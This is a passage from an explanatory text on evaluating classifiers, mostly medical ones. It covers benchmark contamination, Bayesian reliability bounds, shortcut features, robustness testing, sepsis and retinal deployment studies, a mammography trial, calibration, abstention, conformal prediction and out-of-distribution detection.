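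When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over twenty tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some of those problems anyway. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE hadn't reproduced 14.6% of the questions, and its adjusted score was 14.2%, so it answered about 97% of the unreproduced questions correctly. It may be good at such questions, or it may have memorised these too without writing them out. Neither its original score of 98.6% nor its adjusted score supports a bound on its error rate on new questions.

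A buyer also can't rely on a check for contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable, and concludes that contamination can rarely be ruled out. New test items are a better safeguard. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% on 89 programming tasks and 68.0% on altered versions of the same tasks, though some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. Testing on new items is easier for the director than for buyers of language models, because she can use photographs taken after the developers locked the classifier.

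### Starting from what an assessor believes

The binomial bound does not use anything the director knew before the test, such as how carefully the developers worked or how similar classifiers have performed. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge in a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate before the test and is then updated with the results. The whole prior is difficult to justify, however. A director may have good reasons to be 90% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but no reason to divide that 90% among the rates below 1% in any particular way.

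Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only the beliefs she can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that leaves her least confident after the test. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Bishop and colleagues introduced it for safety-critical systems. Salako's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses the same kind of worst case to calculate how likely software is to run without failure in future.

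Salako and Muhammad apply the method to their classifier that decides whether to override a self-driving car. The assessor states how confident she is that it meets the developers' target, and a minimum error rate that no real classifier is likely to beat. The worst prior then puts all its weight on two possibilities. One is a classifier that meets the target but was as unlikely as possible to produce the observed record. The other breaks the claimed limit but was as likely as possible to produce it. The confidence that remains is

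worst-case confidence = (*a* × *G*) ÷ [(*a* × *G*) + (1 − *a*) × *B*]

where *a* is the assessor's prior confidence that the classifier meets the target, and *G* and *B* are the probabilities of the record under the good and the bad possibility.

Suppose the director is 90% confident that the retinal classifier's error rate is at most 1% and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 2%. After *n* patients with no errors, *G* is 0.99ⁿ and *B* is 0.98ⁿ, so she needs 74 patients. The binomial bound would require 149. But no number of error-free patients would give her 95% confidence in the 1% target itself, because the worst prior can put the remaining 10% on an error rate barely above 1%. The test can't distinguish that rate from 1%, so her confidence stays at 90%.

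#### Logs that omit the type of error

Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with what happens when a log records errors without their types. As an example of a good record, they describe a log of 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, with 49,996 correct decisions, two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. A cruder log of the same drives would show four errors but not their types. They don't calculate a confidence from the example, but the binomial bound on the overall error rate would be about 0.018%.

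Salako and Muhammad prove that treating those four as plain errors and computing the worst case can give too much confidence, even though it seems cautious. We can see why by putting the retinal figures into their theorems. Suppose the director also believes that each kind of error affects at least one patient in 10,000, and the classifier makes one error during the test. If the log records the error but not its kind, she reaches 95% confidence in the 2% limit after about 270 patients. If the log records that the error was a false alarm, or that it was a miss, she needs about 600. In the false-alarm case, her worst-case confidence at 270 patients is only about 41%.

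So she needs 600 patients if she knows the type of error, whichever type it was, but apparently only 270 if she doesn't. This is because the worst prior is different for each type. After a false alarm, it is one on which good classifiers almost never raise false alarms and err only by missing cases. After a miss, it is the reverse. No single prior can be both, so the calculation for the crude log has to use a milder one.

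The gap is far larger at the error rates that car makers aim for. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the target is about one error in ten billion decisions. After 900 billion error-free decisions and then one error, an assessor who knows the error's type needs roughly another 10 trillion error-free decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times more than she would calculate from the crude log. If she has stated a minimum only for the overall error rate, and not for each type, her worst-case confidence falls to zero and never recovers. When no errors have occurred, the missing detail makes no difference.

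This result concerns worst cases, and it is less worrying for an assessor who has settled on one prior. Her confidence given the crude log is then an average of her confidence given each possible type, so learning the type can't lower it in every case. But an assessor who presents her figure as the most pessimistic that her beliefs allow must make sure that no split of the errors would give a lower one. Salako and Muhammad propose running the calculation for every possible split and keeping the lowest result. Four errors have five possible splits, from four false alarms to four misses. A clinic can avoid the extra work by recording the type of each error.

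### Dependent cases, a changed mix and a faulty standard

Passing the test supports a claim about a classifier's average error rates on patients like those tested, in the stated conditions. Langford's model assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution, which he calls its only unverifiable assumption. This assumption clearly fails if the developers count eyes instead of patients, because whatever makes one eye hard to judge often affects the other. In *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020) analysed 100 infants, of whom 20 had serious retinal disease in both eyes and 9 in one, giving 49 diseased eyes but only 29 diseased infants. One of their solutions is to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole infants. The retinal clinics avoid this problem by giving each patient one verdict,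 but the classifier may still make the same error on patients photographed by the same nurse on the same dim afternoon.

A long run of error-free tests doesn't remove the problem of dependence between them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence calculated by assuming independence becomes increasingly optimistic as tests accumulate. Salako and Muhammad modelled an assessor who has some doubt about independence, and let the chance of an error depend on the previous outcome. As error-free cases accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first, then falls towards zero. A very long error-free run could come from a long stretch of easy conditions, and under the worst-case prior this explanation becomes increasingly probable as the run grows.

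The mix of patients also has to stay the same. If it changes, average performance can get worse even if every patient meets the conditions and the classifier performs as well as before in each age group, as at the university clinic where half the patients were under 40. A new site may have a different mix and differ in many other ways that the test didn't cover.

The bound also assumes that the labels are correct. For the self-driving car, the correct decision is hard to determine after the classifier intervenes, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and Salako and Muhammad don't model the uncertainty this adds. Even careful reference standards can give different results. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the same retinal system had a sensitivity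 of 97.3% per eye against one standard and 79.6% against another, both from the same reading centre. If the required minimum were 85%, the system would have passed only against the first standard.

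## Finding conditions nobody wrote down

A classifier can pass a fair test and still depend on a condition missing from its specification. Suppose the cameras in the original hospitals print the department's name in a corner of each photograph, and retinopathy is far more common in the eye department than in the diabetes department. Part of the classifier's 95% could come from reading that text. Every photograph in the test set has the text too, so the test wouldn't reveal the problem. A new clinic with one camera and no departments could meet every condition in the specimen specification and still get worse results.

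Researchers call a feature like this a shortcut. It predicts the correct label in the data the developers have, but it isn't the feature they wanted the classifier to use.

### The hospital in the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a real shortcut of this kind. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, and used X-rays from Indiana only for testing. The share of X-rays with recorded pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

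The network trained on both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also much lower on each training institution alone, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

The pooled score can be higher than both because AUC is based on pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, and a network that recognises the hospital gets many pairs right from that alone. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. In about 73% of pairs, then, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. A rule that always scores Mount Sinai higher gets all of those pairs right and, by chance, half of the 25% that come from a single hospital, for a total of about 86%. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

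A network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two institutions. That shows the information is in the X-rays, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, the researchers built groups of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the institutions. When 5% of patients at both institutions had pneumonia, the pneumonia network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When the rates were 9% at one and 1% at the other, its score rose on the test set but not in Indiana.

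This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a clue. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Newer classifiers can still pick up shortcuts. In 2026, Shakhovska and colleagues planted a cue, and a text classifier picked it up.

### Equal scores from different classifiers

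*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on the test but behave differently on other inputs. The researchers trained copies of a retinal classifier that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies' scores were close together on camera types in the training set and further apart on a camera type missing from it.

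This is a practical case of the finitude problem, since the same examples and code produced copies that handle a new camera in several different ways. Developers who keep the copy with the best test score are choosing more or less at random among those ways.

The pneumonia study may show the same thing. On Mount Sinai's X-rays, the network trained only there and the one trained at both institutions had almost equal AUCs, 0.802 and 0.805. On Indiana's X-rays, their AUCs were 0.756 and 0.815. Indiana had few cases, so chance could explain the gap, and the two networks had different training data. But someone choosing between them at Mount Sinai would have had no reason to expect a gap.

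### What "robust" has to specify

Developers often call a classifier "robust", which could mean almost anything. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a definition with four parts. The *target* is the thing that should stay stable, such as the rate of correct verdicts. The *modifier* is the thing that changes, such as the camera. The *domain* is the set of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. A target *T* is robust to a modifier *M* if

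distance between *T* and (*T* when someone sets *M* to *m*) ≤ tolerance, for every *m* in the domain

For example, the retinal classifier's accuracy is robust to the camera if it changes by no more than two percentage points when a clinic replaces the original camera with any of three named models. This can be true even if nobody makes every replacement, because the definition concerns what would happen if they did. The right tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote expect it to be much smaller for a system that supports clinical decisions than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

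The definition turns a vague search for hidden conditions into a list of tests. For the retinal classifier, the list might look like this:

| Test | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sites | Rate of correct verdicts | Clinic | Ten clinics picked at random from those that want the classifier | 2 points at any clinic |
| Later dates | Rate of correct verdicts | Month of the photograph | The year after the last training photograph | 2 points in any quarter |
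| One factor | Rate of correct verdicts | Camera | Original and second model, same patients | 1 point |
| Slices | Rate of correct verdicts | Group of patients | Age bands, types of diabetes, nurses, times of day | 3 points in any group |
| Retrained copies | The verdict | Random numbers used in training | Five copies | Any two copies differ on at most 2% of photographs |
| Edited pictures | The verdict | One feature of the picture | Corner text removed or swapped | At most 1% of verdicts change |

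### How to search

Testing at new sites comes first because a new site changes many things at once, including things nobody thought of. The number of sites matters more than the number of patients. If the classifier does well at all ten randomly chosen clinics, it could still do badly at up to about 26% of the clinics that want it, because a random sample of ten would include none of those clinics about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). Ten thousand more patients from the same ten clinics would not lower that figure. Testing on later photographs costs less than testing at new sites, and it avoids the false reassurance of a test set that developers made by shuffling old and new cases together.

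When a classifier does badly at a new clinic, the cause may be the camera, nurses, lighting or patients, so the developers have to change one factor at a time. For example, they could photograph the same 200 patients with both the original camera and the new clinic's. Suppose 24 verdicts that were right with the original camera are wrong with the new one, and 6 that were wrong are now right. Accuracy has fallen by 9 points, and differences between patients can't explain the drop because both cameras photographed the same people. This method can still miss a failure that occurs only when two factors change together.

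Anyone who checks enough slices will find one that looks bad by chance. If the true error rate is 5% everywhere, a slice of 100 patients has about a 3% chance of showing ten or more errors. Among 40 separate slices, the chance that at least one does is about 68%. A slice that looks bad is therefore a hypothesis to test on new patients. Even if the high error rate recurs, it shows where the classifier fails but not why. Patients over 70 differ from younger ones in many ways besides age, so comparing the two groups isn't the kind of intervention that Freiesleben and Grote's definition requires.

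Retrained copies can reveal errors without any labels from a specialist. When two copies disagree about a photograph and there are only two categories, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share *d* of the photographs, their average error rate is therefore at least *d* ÷ 2. Suppose two copies disagree on 3% of photographs from the original camera and 16% from a second one. Their average error rate on the second camera is at least 8%, so at least one copy fails the 95% claim there.

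Agreement between the copies is much weaker evidence. Climate scientists gain confidence in a result when many different models produce it, but copies of one classifier may well rely on the same shortcut.

The developers can find out which features produce a verdict by editing the photographs. They might cover the corner text on 500 of them and count how many verdicts change. A black rectangle is unusual in a retinal photograph and could change a verdict by itself, so they should also cover an equally large patch of empty background. If covering the text changes 60 verdicts and covering the background changes 8, the text matters. A coloured map of the regions that influenced a verdict can help the developers choose what to cover, but they still need to cover it to test its effect.

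Once the developers find a hidden condition, they can add it to the specification or try to remove the classifier's dependence on it. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish testing robustness, which leaves the classifier as it is, from improving it, which usually means training a new one. Developers can, for example, train on extra copies of the pictures with altered backgrounds. The new classifier then needs its own test on photographs nobody has used.

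### Classifiers that run on a prompt

If a clinic asks a language model to sort referral letters into "urgent" and "routine", the prompt becomes one more condition. It includes details that few people would think to write down, such as which category comes first. A single instruction can matter a great deal, as it did when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen.

The developers can treat wording, order and model version as three modifiers and the verdict as the target. For order, they run every letter twice, with "urgent" listed first and then second. If the verdict changes for 80 letters in 1,000, exactly one verdict in each of those 80 pairs is wrong, so the average error rate over the two orders is at least 4%. If 70 of the 80 changes are towards whichever category is listed first, the order itself is biasing the verdicts.

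Tests of wording need a control, because many language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose running the same prompt twice changes the verdict on 4% of letters, while switching between two wordings with the same meaning changes it on 11%. Only the extra 7 points or so are a sign of sensitivity to wording. The developers should choose the alternative wordings before seeing any results, and should include some that a busy receptionist might type.

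Each new version of the model needs the whole set of tests again. The overall score may barely change even when many individual verdicts do, because new errors can replace old ones. Developers can find the changed verdicts by comparing the two versions' output on each letter, and they need new labels only if they want to know which version is right.

### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

External validation means testing a classifier on data from somewhere other than where its developers built it, and preferably having other people run the test. A well-known case involves a model that Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released in 2018. The model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

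Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model raised an alert for 18% of patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis (HealthDay, *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question*, 2021). Only 12% of alerts were correct.

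Part of the gap came from the reference standard. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by clinicians' actions, such as ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. The model also took antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could do well by relying on that suspicion. The unlisted condition was that somebody had already noticed the patient was ill, but an alert is most useful before that happens.

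The Michigan test changed the hospital, the labels and the timing together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own past patients. The new version beat the old one at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14, while Emory, in Atlanta, needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected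 or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with the right local threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The study also left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of evaluation and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using scores that early. The same written condition excluded 9.8% of sepsis cases at one site and 30.1% at another.

### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

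The hidden condition in Thailand was that clinics could take pictures good enough for the classifier to accept, which had little to do with wrong verdicts. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used a retinal classifier from Google. The classifier had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests, and its designers had sensibly made it reject pictures below a certain quality. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their pictures, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a report in MIT Technology Review.

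Patients with rejected pictures had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also sent every picture over the internet for processing, and staff at one clinic with a slow connection screened only ten patients in the first two hours. An accuracy test would not have revealed any of these problems. An earlier validation, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 Thai images, all of them gradable.

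Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) later measured the accuracy of the classifier's verdicts at nine Thai primary-care sites in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. For sight-threatening disease, the classifier had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists who checked its work. The verdicts were therefore good in ordinary clinics. But 31.5% of the 7,651 patients still needed a referral for eye disease, poor vision or an ungradable picture, and a health ministry has to plan for all of these referrals.

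When the classifier moved into busy clinics, its verdicts remained accurate, but a smaller share of patients got one. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, accuracy and the share of patients who get a verdict are two targets, and they responded differently to the same modifier, the move into busy clinics. A specification that covers only accuracy can be correct and still leave the director unprepared for more patients going without a verdict.

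### Breast screening in Sweden

Unlike the sepsis and Thai studies, the Swedish MASAI trial compared similar patients with and without the classifier. Its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). In the other group, software scored each mammogram first. One radiologist then read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

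The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if the confidence interval ruled out a rate more than 20% higher, and it did. The result doesn't show that the software reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

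Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. We can reconstruct the sensitivities from the cancers that screening found, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000:

6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%, and 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 that screening found, since interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The software also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, which would be useful even if the cancer results were the same.

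### What a randomised trial tests

Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce is due to how the mammograms were read. The trial tested a particular piece of software together with its thresholds, its rule for when one reader is enough, and Swedish radiologists who could see its marks.

Results can depend heavily on the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, on old mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 45.0% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not detected at screening. Whether a high score leads to a diagnosis depends on who sees it and what they do next. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used the software as an independent third reader and hid its results from the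 radiologists, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The study's results apply to that arrangement, so a hospital can't use them to predict what would happen under MASAI's.

The philosopher Alex London made the case for copying drug trials. He pointed out that doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Classifiers are similarly opaque and rely on associations, so perhaps trials can justify them too. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, object that medical practice has shown that trials work for drugs despite their opacity, not because of it, so the similarity doesn't guarantee that trials will work for software. They prefer to treat the analogy as a source of research methods. Grote and colleagues add that trials of machine-learning models raise methodological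 problems that could undermine the data from those trials.

One such problem is that software, unlike a drug, often changes after its trial. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its main result in January 2026. By then, the study of old mammograms had a newer version to compare. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the version in the trial, but did no better on interval cancers. The trial doesn't cover how radiologists would respond to the newer version's scores, even though the change looks like an improvement. Repeating a trial of 100,000 women for every update isn't feasible.

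Blinding is also harder. A placebo can keep a doctor from knowing which patients got the drug, but a radiologist who sees the software's marks knows she has them, and may read more or less carefully as a result.

Trials are also a poor way to find shortcuts. If every trial site has the feature that the classifier depends on, the classifier will do well in the trial and fail at sites without it. A search for hidden conditions can reveal that dependence, for example on a particular camera, but only a comparison of patients' outcomes can show whether a clinic does better with the classifier than without it.

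### Features that people don't use

A surprising feature can be legitimate evidence rather than a shortcut. A network might detect disease from a faint pattern in the blood vessels that no specialist has noticed. In an adversarial attack, someone reverses a network's verdict by making a change to a picture that is too small for people to see. According to a common explanation that Freiesleben and Grote describe, networks use every pattern that helps them predict the label, including patterns that people can't perceive, and attackers alter those patterns. Some researchers conclude that developers should separate the legitimate features from the rest, which Freiesleben and Grote consider extremely hard.

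The hospital where an X-ray was taken is evidence about whether the patient has pneumonia, because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. Suppose a shadow on the lung is five times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without. A patient with that shadow would have about a 72% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where the rate was 34.2%, but only about a 6% chance at the NIH, where it was 1.2%. A good doctor takes this difference into account, and it would be odd to call it a mistake when a classifier does the same.

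But the hospital is evidence of pneumonia only while the two pneumonia rates don't change, and it was no use in Indiana. A doctor who already knows that her ward is full of pneumonia patients may also combine that knowledge with the classifier's verdict, which counts the same evidence twice. If she wants to know what is visible in *this* lung, the hospital shouldn't influence the answer.

The test of a feature should therefore be whether its link with the disease would hold under the changes the classifier is likely to meet, and whether the claim about the verdict allows for it, not whether people use the feature. Grote and colleagues point out that we often know too little about causes to judge this in advance, so developers have to find out by trial and error. The faint vessel pattern's link with the disease might hold at every new site and on every camera, and the director could then rely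 on the pattern without knowing what it is. She would have more trouble writing it into the specification, because a nurse can't check that a photograph preserves a pattern nobody can see. The developers could give her a measurable substitute, such as the resolution below which the verdicts start to change.

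## Accepting, refusing or pooling single judgements

A classifier gives two patients at the same clinic the verdict "do not refer", after putting the probability of damage at 1% for one and 45% for the other. Its average accuracy, 95%, is the same for both patients, and so is the predictive value of "do not refer", because that is an average over everyone who gets the verdict. Deciding whether to believe one of these verdicts therefore takes more information about the case, and the obvious first thing to check is the classifier's own probability.

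### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its own verdict, so it is 99% for the first patient and 55% for the second. These numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the categories, but only because the developers' code rescales them. Nothing in the rescaling makes a confidence of 80% correct 80% of the time. A classifier for which this does hold, at every level of confidence, is calibrated:

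P(verdict is correct, given confidence *c*) = *c*

To measure calibration, the developers sort labelled photographs into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of correct verdicts. The photographs must not come from the training set. Here are invented results for 10,000 of them:

| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
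| 50–90% | 1,000 | 80% | 77% | 3 points |
| 90–95% | 1,000 | 93% | 89% | 4 points |
| 95–99% | 2,000 | 97% | 95% | 2 points |
| 99–100% | 6,000 | 99.5% | 99% | 0.5 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of photographs in each group. It is 1.4 points here, and the classifier is slightly overconfident in every group. The developers can usually shrink the gaps by replacing each confidence with the share of judgements that were correct at that level, but they then need new photographs to check the result. The error also depends on how the photographs are grouped, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a wide group can cancel out.

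A classifier can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for a subgroup. Suppose it gives verdicts on 1,000 patients, each with 80% confidence, and 800 are right, so its calibration at that confidence level is perfect. Of these patients, 800 have type 2 diabetes and 200 have type 1. If 700 verdicts are right in the larger group and 100 in the smaller, the classifier's accuracy is 87.5% for type 2 and only 50% for type 1. Developers can check calibration in any subgroup they think of, provided it has enough patients, but not for a single patient.

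Calibration can also fail when the disease becomes rarer. Suppose a locked classifier is calibrated for a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and it outputs an 80% probability for one patient's photograph. The photograph has raised the odds of disease from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, the same photograph raises the odds from 1:99 to 36:99, a probability of about 27%, but the classifier still outputs 80%.

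A calibrated classifier can still be useless. If 10% of patients have a disease, a classifier that gives every patient a 10% probability of having it is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish one patient from another. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) treats calibration and failure detection (separating correct verdicts from wrong ones) as different goals.

### Abstention

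If some verdicts are more doubtful than others, the classifier can withhold those and leave the cases to a person. Two numbers describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases that get a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. Using the same 10,000 photographs, and refusing the least confident verdicts first, the developers would find:

| Share refused | Verdicts given | Wrong verdicts | Selective risk | Extra refusals per error avoided |
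|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | |
| 10% | 9,000 | 270 | 3.0% | 4 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 160 | 2.0% | 9 |
| 40% | 6,000 | 60 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 24 | 0.8% | 83 |

The first 1,000 refusals remove 230 errors, but raising the refusal rate from 40% to 70% adds 3,000 refusals and removes only 36 more errors. How many judgements to refuse also depends on how much time the specialists have and how much harm an error does, neither of which is in the table.

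In the retinal clinics, abstention achieves less than it appears to in the table. Patients go to a specialist whether the classifier abstains or returns "refer". Abstention therefore changes what happens only to patients who would otherwise have received "do not refer", and the clinic could get the same effect by lowering the classifier's threshold for "refer". Abstention adds something when it leads to a different response, such as a second photograph, or when it matters that the patient isn't told the classifier found damage.

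Refusing the most doubtful verdicts depends only on how the verdicts are ordered, so it can work even with an overconfident classifier, as long as the more confident verdicts are right more often. Sometimes they aren't. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compared nine scores for ordering verdicts on 11 public data sets. Three common uncertainty scores worked well with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the features as independent within each category. Average accuracy on the verdicts that remained was about 82% when the most doubtful 10% were refused, and between 91% and 92% when 90% were refused. With a generative forest, which combines many decision trees into one probability model, the same scores gave 83.8% accuracy when 10% were refused but only 81.4% when 90% were refused. The most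 certain tenth of the forest's verdicts were therefore wrong more often, on average, than the most certain nine-tenths.

Developers therefore have to draw up a table like the one above for their own classifier. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argued that researchers should judge every confidence score this way, by whether it filters out wrong verdicts, across the kinds of shift the classifier will meet in use. They should also report coverage alongside the error rate, because accuracy does little for patients who get no verdict, as in the Thai clinics.

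### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of categories and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. The procedure is short:

1. Take *n* labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its correct label. A high score means the classifier did badly.
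3. Choose an error allowance α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, score each possible category as if it were the correct label, and output every category whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 99 calibration cases and an allowance of 10%, the position is 100 × 0.9, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

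The reason this works has nothing to do with how good the classifier is. Add the new case to the 99 and there are 100 scores. If nothing but chance distinguishes the new case from the others, its true label's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, leaving ties aside. It holds one of the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, and in exactly those cases it is no higher than the cut-off. Hence

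P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

A poor classifier satisfies this too, by producing larger sets.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.30, a category enters the set only when the classifier gives it a probability of at least 70%. With an allowance of 2%, the cutoff would be the 98th smallest score. If that score were 0.85, any category with a probability of at least 15% would enter the set.

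| Probability of damage | Set with 10% allowance | Set with 2% allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | "refer" | "refer" |
| 60% | empty | "refer", "do not refer" |
| 4% | "do not refer" | "do not refer" |

The procedure can return an empty set for a doubtful photograph because the classifier is right 95% of the time and only 90% was requested, so it can leave some photographs without a category and still meet the target. An empty set and a set of two categories are both good reasons to ask a specialist. The error allowance also has a minimum. With 99 cases, any allowance below 1% requires the 100th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only safe output is every category every time.

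The guarantee gives a patient less assurance than it seems to, because it is an average over cases. If the sets contain the correct label for 95% of patients with type 2 diabetes, who make up four-fifths of the total, and for 70% of the rest, the average is 90% and the guarantee holds. At a prevalence of 10%, it would hold even for a procedure that answered "do not refer" for everybody and missed every diseased eye. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the sets that contain a single category. With a weaker classifier, half of the sets might contain both categories. Those can't be wrong, so all of the errors fall in the other half, where the error rate could be 20%.

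Developers can calibrate separately for each type of diabetes, or for each category, which gives every group its own guarantee but requires calibration cases for each one. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. For one particular set of 99, the cut-off's true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three points.

Exchangeability is the assumption that only chance distinguishes the new case from the calibration cases. More exactly, every order of the 100 cases has to be equally probable. Random draws from one population meet this requirement, but next year's patients may not. When Shakhovska and colleagues calibrated on January's messages, the resulting sets contained the correct category less often every month. Exchangeability is an operating condition and belongs in the specification with the others, but a nurse can't check it by looking at one photograph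 because it concerns how the cases arise.

### Inputs unlike the training examples

A receptionist uploads a scan of an insurance card by mistake, and the classifier assigns it a category. Researchers call such an input "out of distribution" and have designed many scores to detect it. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) set out two separate tasks, predicting whether a judgement is wrong and detecting whether an input comes from a different distribution. It tested the same simple score on both, the highest probability the network gives to any category.

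| Score | What goes in | Sign of an out-of-range input | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Probabilities of the categories | No category has a high probability | Strange inputs that get a confident verdict |
| Energy | The raw numbers behind those probabilities | The numbers are small overall | The same |
| Mahalanobis distance | The network's internal features | Features far from the average of every category | Strange inputs with familiar features |
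| Likelihood | The input, in a second model trained to describe normal inputs | A low probability | Strange inputs that the second model finds probable |

The Mahalanobis distance needs a little explanation. Before its final step, a network reduces a picture to a list of numbers, *z*, its features. For each category, the developers compute the average features, μ, and a table Σ of how the features vary together. The squared distance is

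(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

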